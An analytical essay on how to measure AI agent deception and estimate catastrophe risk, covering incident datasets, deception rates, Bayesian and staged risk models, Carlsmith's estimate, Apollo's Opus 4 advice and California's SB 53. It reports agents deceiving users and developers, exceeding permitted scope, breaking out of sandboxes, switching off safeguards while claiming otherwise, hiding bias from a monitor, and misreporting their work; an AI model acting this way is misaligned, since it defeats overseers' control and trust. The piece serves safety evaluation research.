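METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both used deception and knowingly went beyond its permitted scope. In 5 cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

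Deception is much more common in METR's sample than in the table, partly because METR (2026) uses a broader definition that includes choosing a method for its lower risk of getting caught. METR took 21 of the 44 cases from Anthropic's safety reports and 18 from its own capability tests, so the sample mostly reflects what testers noticed and thought worth describing. Still, it suggests that agents that exceed their permissions often conceal it, so deception may be a useful sign of overreach even when the deception itself causes no damage.

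### Rates with a denominator

Some developers' figures do give a rate. Williams and colleagues counted seven kinds of misleading behaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The most common occurred in 0.32% of replies, and the rates for all seven add up to 1.1%. One reply can belong to several categories, so the share of replies that were misleading is between 0.32% and 1.1%, or roughly 3 to 11 million per billion.

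Even allowing for many unreported harms, the number of recorded serious incidents is tiny by comparison. Most deception in chat must therefore do little or no lasting damage, perhaps because users notice it or because nothing important depends on the answer.

OpenAI has also published a deception rate for its own coding agents, which work with real files and tools. According to AINews, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and found deception in less than 1% of the traffic. About 1,000 conversations, or at most about 1 in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from staff trying to provoke misbehaviour. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

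If the monitor had caught every case, finding none in ten million sessions would mean that the true rate was very probably below 1 in 3 million. That would be good evidence that severe scheming is rare in this kind of work. However, the monitor may have missed cases, and the figure covers only the work that OpenAI was monitoring, which did not include the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

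Measured deception rates also depend heavily on who or what labels the replies. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 4.8% of o3's replies on conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. A month later, in its study of anti-scheming training, it reported 31.4% for o3, also on conversations meant to represent real use. Both figures are for nominally the same model, so the choice of conversations and the grader's definition of deception probably explain much of the more than sixfold difference.

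### Why deception in real use is hard to label

Even careful graders can disagree about labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. To apply that label, a researcher has to know something about what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

A comparison with animals shows why behaviour alone may not reveal whether an AI system is trying to deceive. A dog whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit.

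A similar ambiguity arises when a model learns to hide bias. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It may have planned this, or training may only have given it a reflex to describe some people more harshly. The applicants would be harmed either way, but a detector built to find planning might miss the reflex.

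Like Summerfield and colleagues, they raise the problem of role-play. They add that a prompt can apparently change what a model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found similar confusion outside the laboratory, in models that mistook real use for a test or a role-play and adjusted their answers accordingly.

Real incidents don't involve the artificial prompts of a test, but they are harder to investigate. To find out whether Opus 4.6 lied about saving the files, a researcher could repeat the session with one change, such as telling the model that the user has the folder open. If the model no longer made the false claim, the claim would seem to depend on what the model expected the user to believe. If the claim persisted, a mistake or a habit would be more likely. Repeating the session requires a full record of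 it, and a screenshot on X rarely contains enough to reconstruct one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing reporting systems rely largely on public data, which leaves out potentially sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history.

Smith and colleagues considered written reasoning a sound basis for labels on the models of 2025 but doubted that it would remain sufficient. Models now leave much more of their reasoning unwritten. Reruns like the UK institute's don't depend on written reasoning. Developers could also rerun incidents from ordinary use, but only if they keep the session, the files and the exact version of the model until someone has had time to investigate.

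## Estimating the probability of catastrophe

An evaluator has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by combining test scores, forecasts and incident records in a calculation, because none of them measures it. Some of the inputs will be guesses. In the worked examples below, every number without a named source is illustrative.

### How far a test result should move an estimate

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it would go on to do serious damage in use. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a test result should change this estimate:

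posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the share of dangerous models that would produce the result divided by the share of harmless models that would.

Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and that 90% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones deceive someone in a contrived scenario. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, so seeing deception raises the odds that the model is dangerous from 1:9 to 1.125:9, a probability of about 11%. Even an alarming transcript should hardly change the estimate. If another test is positive for 50% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a positive result raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%.

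The two tests are about equally informative when a model passes, although the contrived scenario is far less informative when a model fails. In the contrived scenario, 10% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones stay honest, so honesty halves the odds that a model is dangerous and lowers the probability to about 5%. In the other test, 50% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones pass, so a pass lowers the probability to between 5% and 6%.

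Evaluation awareness makes both a pass and a failure less informative. If dangerous models recognise the second test often enough that 90% of them pass instead of 50%, a pass lowers the estimate from 10% to only 9.5%, and a failure raises it to 18% instead of 53%.

An evaluator with several tests can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the tests' errors are independent. Two positive results with a ratio of 10 each would then raise the estimate from 10% to 92%. But if the second test only rewords the first, a harmless model that failed one will probably fail the other, so the second result adds almost no evidence.

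The ratios are hard to measure because researchers would need a group of models that had done serious damage and a group that had not. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses failures in contained scenarios as a substitute for real damage. It gave 13 frontier models a score for loss-of-control risk and compared the score with how often each model failed, for example by hiding a second objective behind compliant answers or joining other AI systems to get around a constraint. The correlation was 0.84, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Because the failures were simulated, this is good evidence that the score predicts behaviour in other tests, but not yet that it predicts damage.

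*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls Bayesian updating the natural framework for AI risk, because it lets modellers start from expert judgement and revise it as evaluations come in. The revised estimate is only as reliable as the likelihood ratio used to calculate it. If our evaluator can't tell whether 5% or 20% of harmless models would fail the better test, a failure could justify any estimate from 22% to 53%.

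### What a clean record rules out

A model often passes every run. If the true rate of some behaviour is *p*, the chance of seeing none of it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the event rate is 3 in 10,000. If the model then performs 100 million runs in deployment, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 events. Lowering that upper bound to one event would take 300 million clean test runs. If the scorer catches only half of the cases, all these bounds double.

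Other industries also have to estimate the probability of failures too rare to measure by testing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) cites an American aviation rule that failures preventing a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Nobody could fly the three billion failure-free hours needed to show this through testing. Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and work out which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down.

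Better sampling can help estimate the probability of rare events in language models. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from the most dangerous prompts in a test. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many replies and periodically move the computing budget to those that seem to be heading towards the rare event, judging by the model's internal activity. They weight each reply so that this extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate. A related approach in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits the event into levels. If 1 reply in 100 reaches the first level, 1 in 100 of those reaches the second, and 1 in 100 of those reaches the event, the event's probability is 1 in a million. A tester can estimate each step from a few thousand samples.

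That paper also proposes a way to score these estimates that works even when a method returns exactly zero, and that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in deployment, even though zero is the obvious estimate after a test that finds no such behaviour.

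These methods need a clear definition of the event and a way to recognise progress towards it. That is feasible for a toxic reply but much harder for an agent's plan that takes a day and depends on how other people's servers respond.

### A chain from runs to harm

To get from a rate of misbehaviour to an expected amount of harm, an evaluator can multiply the links in the chain:

expected serious harms = high-stakes runs × chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × chance that nobody stops it

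Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that a company runs an agent 10,000 times a year on work where a serious harm is possible. The agent attempts something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 runs, has the skill to succeed in 5% of its attempts, and escapes the safeguards 20% of the time:

10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

That is roughly a 1% chance of one serious harm in a year. If a new version succeeds in 50% of its attempts, the chance rises to about 10%. The new version is no more deceptive than the old one, so both would get the same score on a deception test.

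The company has to estimate the first term from its own usage records. Forecasts of misbehaviour can help estimate the second, and tests of agentic capability can help estimate the third. The fourth depends on how well the company's monitoring works against an agent that is trying to avoid it. Not every serious harm is a catastrophe, so the evaluator needs one more term for the chance that the damage reaches that scale.

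Published evaluations rarely report enough data to estimate the probability of catastrophe. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) separates the chance that an agent tries to act outside its permitted scope from the chance that its environment fails to block the action. The observed rate of escapes is the product of the two, so a high rate may mean that the agent tries often, that the environment blocks few attempts, or both. Bouke examined 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment had allowed an out-of-scope action to take effect. None of the evaluations recorded all the data needed to estimate the whole process.

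Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a longer chain after the Hugging Face incident. An agent has to choose a forbidden shortcut, escape containment, gain usable access, keep it for long enough, and avoid detection. They set the probability of each step with formulas that depend on the agent's capability, the pressure to score well and the strength of various controls. They then simulated 100,000 runs for each of four sets of controls:

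| Controls | Simulated runs ending in an outside incident |
|---|---|
| All weak | 2.5% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.9% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.1% |
| All strong | 0.3% |

None of the inputs comes from data, and Ozer and colleagues warn that the percentages are meaningful only within the model. They are more confident in the ranking of the sets of controls, which held across 300 repetitions with every coefficient altered by up to 25%. But their formulas assume that stronger controls always reduce risk, and changes of that size can't reverse this, so the set with every control strong was almost certain to rank first. The exercise is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Capability had the largest influence on whether a simulated run ended in an incident, followed by weak monitoring.

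### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The links can rise together because the abilities behind them tend to improve together. In the company's example, suppose the new version succeeds in 50% of its attempts and also escapes the safeguards 60% of the time. The expected number of harms is then 0.3, thirty times the original figure. An evaluator who updated only the success rate would have expected a tenfold rise. Ozer and colleagues built this dependence into their simulation by letting capability affect several steps. Among simulated runs in the top fifth for both agent capability and weak monitoring, the incident rate was 6.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% for all runs with weak controls.

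Agents also try again after failing. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, four attempts give a 19% chance of at least one success. If the agent learns from each failure and doubles its chances each time, from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40%, the figure is 59%. An evaluator who measured only first attempts would miss most of that risk.

Bouke's model shows how much depends on what else can end a run. On each attempt, the agent may finish the task properly, stop safely, or escape its permitted scope. Let *s*, *g* and *e* be the chances of these three outcomes, and *h* their sum. If they stay constant, the chance of an escape within *K* attempts is:

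(*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

With unlimited attempts this becomes *e* / *h*. If a task is impossible, *s* is zero. An agent with a 0.1% chance of escaping and a 0.9% chance of giving up safely on each attempt will then eventually escape in 10% of runs. If it never gives up and nobody stops it, it will eventually escape in all of them. An agent's tendency to give up can therefore matter as much as its tendency to cheat, and there is some evidence that developers can change the former. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible coding tasks in which the option to abort reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. But only 26 of the 102 evaluations counted a safe stop as a separate outcome.

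The sum also counts every serious harm equally, regardless of severity, which causes a different error. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 serious harms cost $1 million each and the remaining one costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, and the $10 billion harm accounts for 91% of it. A sample of 100 recorded incidents would have about a 90% chance of including no $10 billion harm, and the estimated average would then be only $1 million.

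Finally, the chain may leave out a route to harm or a condition for it. The company's estimate covers only attempts at something harmful, so it is lower than the total risk, which also includes honest mistakes such as deleting the wrong database. Leaving out a necessary condition, such as a second person's approval, makes the estimate too high.

### When every copy shares a disposition

In its calculation, the company also wrongly treats the 10,000 runs as independent, like rolls of a die, when they are all runs of one model. If training has left that model with a harmful disposition, every copy has it.

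Suppose there is a 99% chance that the model never attempts anything harmful, and a 1% chance that it has a harmful disposition and makes an attempt in 1 of every 100 high-stakes runs. The attempt rate, averaged over the two possibilities, is still 1 in 10,000. But if the model has the disposition, we should expect about 100 attempts and one serious harm over the year.

| | Separate chances | Shared disposition |
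|---|---|---|
| Expected serious harms | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Chance of at least two | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 380 |

The expected number of harms is the same, and the chance of any harm is slightly lower, but repeated harm is more than fifty times as likely. The expected number also depends on the strength of the disposition. If a model with the disposition made an attempt in every high-stakes run, the expected number would be 1% of 100, or 1, which is a hundred times the original answer.

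Ten thousand clean test runs would practically rule out a disposition that shows itself in 1 run in 100, provided that the tests resemble the high-stakes work. But they would provide very little evidence about a disposition that appears only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it, and another 10,000 runs of the same tests wouldn't help.

A shared disposition does give the company one advantage, because catching one copy exposes all of them. In this example, the safeguards stop 80% of attempts. If the company withdraws the model after the first attempt it catches, a model with the weaker disposition makes 1.25 attempts on average, and its expected harm falls from 1 to 0.0125. The company loses this protection if it dismisses the first case as an isolated bug, or if many copies act before anyone can respond. For scale, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

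Bouke gives limits on the chance that at least one of several agents running at once escapes. These limits hold whether or not the agents' escapes are linked. If each of *N* agents has a probability *F* of escaping, the chance is between *F* and *N* × *F*, capped at 1. For 100 agents with a 1% chance each, it is anywhere from 1% to 100%. It would be 63% if the agents were independent, but agents that share a model, a server or an impossible task are not.

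### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known staged estimate of AI catastrophe, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), covers the world as a whole rather than one company's agent. Carlsmith considers AI systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would help them. He asks whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He breaks the question into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

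Nate Soares, a far more pessimistic researcher, gave his own rough figures for the same steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building ones that would seek power against human wishes but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
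| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | about 5% | about 69% |

Deception mainly affects the third step. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment unless a system actively and successfully deceived its developers. He was unsure how common that would be, because the system would have to care about being deployed and avoid detection. Evidence from deception tests should therefore change the 40% estimate for this step. If it raised that estimate to 60% and the others stayed the same, Carlsmith's total would rise from about 5% to about 8%.

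He asks readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. When he entered low and high values for each step, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022, about a year after first publishing the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Does multiplying many steps give answers that are too low?

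Soares objects to the method as well as the numbers. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50%. With *n* steps, this pushes the answer towards 1 in 2^*n*, whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, so Soares suspects that the format produced it. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

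Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer, however many steps there are, as long as each probability correctly assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people find it hard to imagine a world where those steps have happened. If companies have deployed power-seeking systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, something has already gone badly wrong with how people build and govern AI. The same cause would make the next step more likely, so the later probabilities should often be much higher than they first seem.

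Soares caught himself making the error when he got 77% from a three-step version of the argument and 69% from the six-step version, although both describe the same event. Carlsmith's three-step and six-step versions both come to about 5%, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because he deliberately made them consistent.

Restating the argument in terms of survival does not solve the problem either. In Carlsmith's survival version, humanity survives if any one of several steps fails, which tends to make survival look likely. Soares offers an opposing argument in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If someone assigns these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival is only 22.5%. Soares does not endorse those figures, but he is concerned that the estimate may depend on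 whether catastrophe or survival is treated as the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

Carlsmith replies that some claims do require many things to go a particular way. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning during a shark attack, you should multiply the probabilities of those events. He thinks a good argument should have as many steps as the event requires. If one cause, such as general incompetence in society's response, would drive several steps, the argument should make that cause a separate step. He also points out that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, for example if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem.

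Carlsmith's argument about survival is more convincing, since Soares's three conditions are not all necessary. Soares is right that a staged estimate needs an independent check. But the staged format explains little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 69%, because both used the same six steps. Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth steps, where Soares's figures are more than twice as high. They disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people would contain a failure once it had begun. Carlsmith expects a very damaging failure to provoke a strong response. Soares thinks that warnings on that scale are unlikely, and that society would waste them if they came.

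The dispute also shows that a staged estimate is likely to be too low. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his steps did not. For a single model, an evaluator can estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, then through three steps and then through six. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and comparing them may reveal which step the evaluator failed to imagine properly.

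### Building risk models with expert panels

Murray and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, try to make such estimates less dependent on one person. They choose specific scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking a hospital with ransomware, and split each one into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They estimate these quantities first for attackers without AI and then for attackers who use it.

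To connect the model to test results, experts estimate how likely a given group of attackers would be to complete a given step if a specific benchmark task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a low and a high value, and their degree of confidence in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. A computer draws values at random from the resulting ranges thousands of times, which produces a spread of possible losses instead of a single number.

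They acknowledge a trade-off in choosing the steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But each extra step requires the modeller to specify in more detail how the attack would happen, which leaves out ways that an expert would have allowed for in a broader judgement. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, so that the combined estimate doesn't correspond to any attack that could take place. This is a second reason, besides Soares's, to distrust a long chain of steps.

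Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of them. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of the nine risk models, and language models simulating experts helped supply the rest. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities. On quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, the human experts disagreed much more with one another, and the language models' estimates tended to show a smaller effect. The language models' estimates also included less uncertainty than the humans' did, particularly for more capable AI. A simulated panel could therefore make a risk look both smaller and better understood than human experts think it is.

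The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They publish the numbers so that other experts can identify any they think are wrong, which is hard to do with a phrase like "significant risk".

The risk from cyberattacks is among the easiest to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a cybersecurity panel can draw on decades of recorded breaches, while a panel on biological weapons must consider attacks that have never happened. A panel on loss of control would have even less evidence. Murray and colleagues can start from the risk of cyberattacks without AI and estimate how much AI adds, but loss of control has no such baseline because the risk exists only with AI. Their nine models also concern people who misuse AI, so none of them estimates how often an AI system would attempt an attack of its own accord.

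Larger panels can at least show how widely opinions differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe various AI harms would be over five years. For each risk, they assigned probabilities to severity levels from negligible to catastrophic under two scenarios, one of which assumed that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Asking for a whole distribution avoids treating every harm as average, but it doesn't resolve the underlying disagreement. For loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes that disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

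### The view that the numbers are too soft to use

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for human extinction. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, as an insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers. There is also no theory of how AI technology and its governance will develop that is comparable to the physics astronomers use, along with data on thousands of smaller impacts, to calculate the risk of an asteroid strike. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

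Their main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median specialist forecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower than that.

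Forecasters' track records can't show whose estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of having the better score. Someone who always exaggerates very small risks can therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who forecast AI catastrophe were unusually worried about AI to begin with, a bias that Carlsmith acknowledges in himself and his friends.

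This is a strong case against treating a figure such as 5% by 2070 as a measurement, but a weaker one against the company's chain. The company can count its high-stakes runs, forecast the number of attempts and later compare the forecast with what happened. It can also test its safeguards by having people or other models attack them. The objection is strongest for the terms nobody can check, such as the 1% chance of a hidden disposition or the chance that a serious harm becomes a catastrophe. Those terms may dominate the answer, and estimating the others more precisely will not correct errors in them.

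Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions. Governments have to justify their decisions to the people their policies burden, and "an expert thinks it is 10%" is a weak justification. A staged estimate partly addresses this problem by showing which assumptions produced the number. Someone who thinks Carlsmith is wrong about incentives can change the 80% and see how little the total changes.

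### One model now and the coming decade

In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as the British radio station Gaydio reported. He worries about AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

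The two statements are compatible because they concern different systems. Suppose today's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, and over the next ten years developers release nine successors, each twice as risky as the one before. All ten models together would carry a risk of about 10%, and about half of that would come from the last one, which doesn't exist yet. Hubinger fears a more sudden change, in which case even less of the risk would come from models that anyone can test today.

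Reports often place his figure beside others that measure something else. Axios also mentions Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes that kill nobody. Carlsmith's estimate concerns humanity permanently losing power by 2070, and Murray and colleagues estimate annual damage in dollars, so an average of these numbers would be meaningless.

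A deception test of a current model provides direct evidence about the risk from that model. It provides evidence about risk over the decade only through what developers carry over to later models, mainly their training methods and their ability to notice when those methods have failed. A clean result today is therefore weak evidence about a far more capable successor. If a test shows that a model too weak to do much damage is deceiving its developers, the estimated probability of catastrophe may hardly change for that model but should rise more for the decade, unless the developers find the cause and can show that the next model doesn't share it.

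## Stating the judgement and deciding what to do

The person who decides whether to release, delay or restrict a model has usually not run the tests, so they need to know which harm an estimate covers, the assumptions behind it and when to stop relying on it. Apollo Research learned this from its advice on an early version of Claude Opus 4, and later publicly rewrote that advice.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

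Apollo argued that this version was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed (an inability argument). But it also warned that the model schemed and deceived at very high rates wherever deception was useful, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally".

Apollo Research had three reasons for the advice. With the goal nudge, the early version schemed much more than any model Apollo had tested by then. Without the nudge, it still schemed at least occasionally on almost every task. Its attempts also looked more agentic and more harmful than any Apollo had seen.

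But Apollo did not know how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards it would have after release, and its scenarios were a poor guide to real use. Apollo erred on the side of caution and meant the advice as a soft recommendation to investigate first. Some readers misunderstood the advice after Anthropic published it. In June 2025, Apollo was still unsure whether it had been adequate or overly cautious.

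Apollo then published a wording that it thought would have been more accurate. The sentence about catastrophic harm is unchanged. In the new version, Apollo specifies that the high rates occurred in its own evaluations, and predicts that "everyday users are likely to experience forms of deception". It also says that before deployment, Anthropic should find out where the scheming comes from, especially without the nudge, and do more safety training.

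The original ruled out catastrophe and then immediately advised against any deployment, so a reader could easily have thought that catastrophe was the reason. The revision bases the advice on everyday deception, such as a false claim to have finished a task, which might waste a user's afternoon. A developer can reduce this harm with more training and keep measuring it after release. Catastrophic harm would require abilities that this version lacked, so the judgement about catastrophe would no longer hold once a later version had them.

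The revised wording is still weak because it predicts what ordinary users will experience from tests that put the model in contrived conflicts. Apollo admits it has trouble basing real-world recommendations on these tests. The prediction also gives no rate, so almost any record from real use would fit it. Anthropic could have checked a specific rate, such as one misleading reply in 1,000.

### Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

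In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports a test in which the company deliberately weakened the model's sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic added that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its real behaviour harder to predict.

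Suppose that Mythos 5.2 stays inside the sandbox whenever it suspects a test and otherwise breaks out as often as Mythos 5 did. Suspicion alone would then explain the thirteenfold drop only if the model suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios. That is possible, given how often it considered whether it was being tested in the UK institute's test. More probably, training has improved the model's behaviour, but by less than the drop suggests.

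The risk rating does not follow the sandbox rate. Anthropic called the overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Its April 2026 report rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and Anthropic (2026) also rated the risk from Mythos 5 "very low". The company raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1 because the incidents in that summer's hacking exercises had made it less certain. The model with the 39% rate had a better rating than the model with the 3.1% rate. This is defensible because the rating also reflects how far the company trusts its own evidence, but a reader who sees only the ratings would conclude that the newer model behaves worse.

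The reasoning behind the word is easier to examine. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment of a kind nobody has found is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. It then lists ways the argument could fail, such as a sudden change in capabilities or propensities as models get larger. A critic who rejects one claim can see which conclusions depend on it.

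Outside reviewers have checked only parts of the assessment. METR (2026) examined how much AI research Mythos 5.2 could do. It found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. METR wrote this on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The review is useful evidence about capability, but METR did not test whether the low misalignment rating is right.

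Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the low rating but describes such assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes". Mowshowitz also asks what higher score on biological threats would have changed Anthropic's decision. The same question applies to misalignment, since readers can't tell from a "low" rating whether a sandbox rate of 10% would have changed it.

A numerical threshold makes disagreement more productive because both sides know which number they are arguing about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the company's measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development. Mowshowitz disputes the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, citing METR's later estimate for Anthropic of a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3.

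Independent tests also suggest that staying inside a sandbox and being honest are separate matters. peralice found that Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Some of the flagged runs first looked like scoring errors because the model's account of its solution sounded honest, but the numbers in that account differed from those in the code. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as often as Opus 5.5. A judgement on this model therefore needs to address everyday deception and high-stakes behaviour separately, as Apollo's did.

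### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, distinguishes deception in a test from deception in use. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. According to the California State Assembly, the deception counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) adds that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

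The other kinds of incident all involve actual harm. For instance, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, a condition legislators added by amendment, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Deception is the only kind a developer may have to report before anyone gets hurt, so the law treats it as a warning sign.

The exemption for tests is sensible, because a developer who had to report every time it provoked deception would have a reason to stop testing for it. But whether the exemption applies depends on what the test was for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a hacking evaluation that was not designed to elicit deception, so the exemption arguably would not cover their attempts to falsify transcripts. The false identities in the UK institute's incident probably fall outside the clause because Mythos 5 used them against strangers,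 not Anthropic.

The condition about catastrophic risk leaves more room for disagreement. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. OpenAI's agents deceived their developer about its controls when they switched off safeguards and told researchers that the safeguards were still on. Whether that materially raised the risk of a billion-dollar loss depends on what the agents could access and do, and the developer judges that first.

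A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. The developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before a release. Deception that appears only in tests may therefore reach the public through this summary, in whatever detail the developer chooses.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, puts less weight on the distinction between testing and use. It calls for developers of the most capable models to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, along with its access to tools and the degree of human oversight. They must keep monitoring the model after release, explain why they consider its risks acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under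 which that explanation would no longer hold. Neither Apollo's advice nor a one-word rating meets this last requirement.

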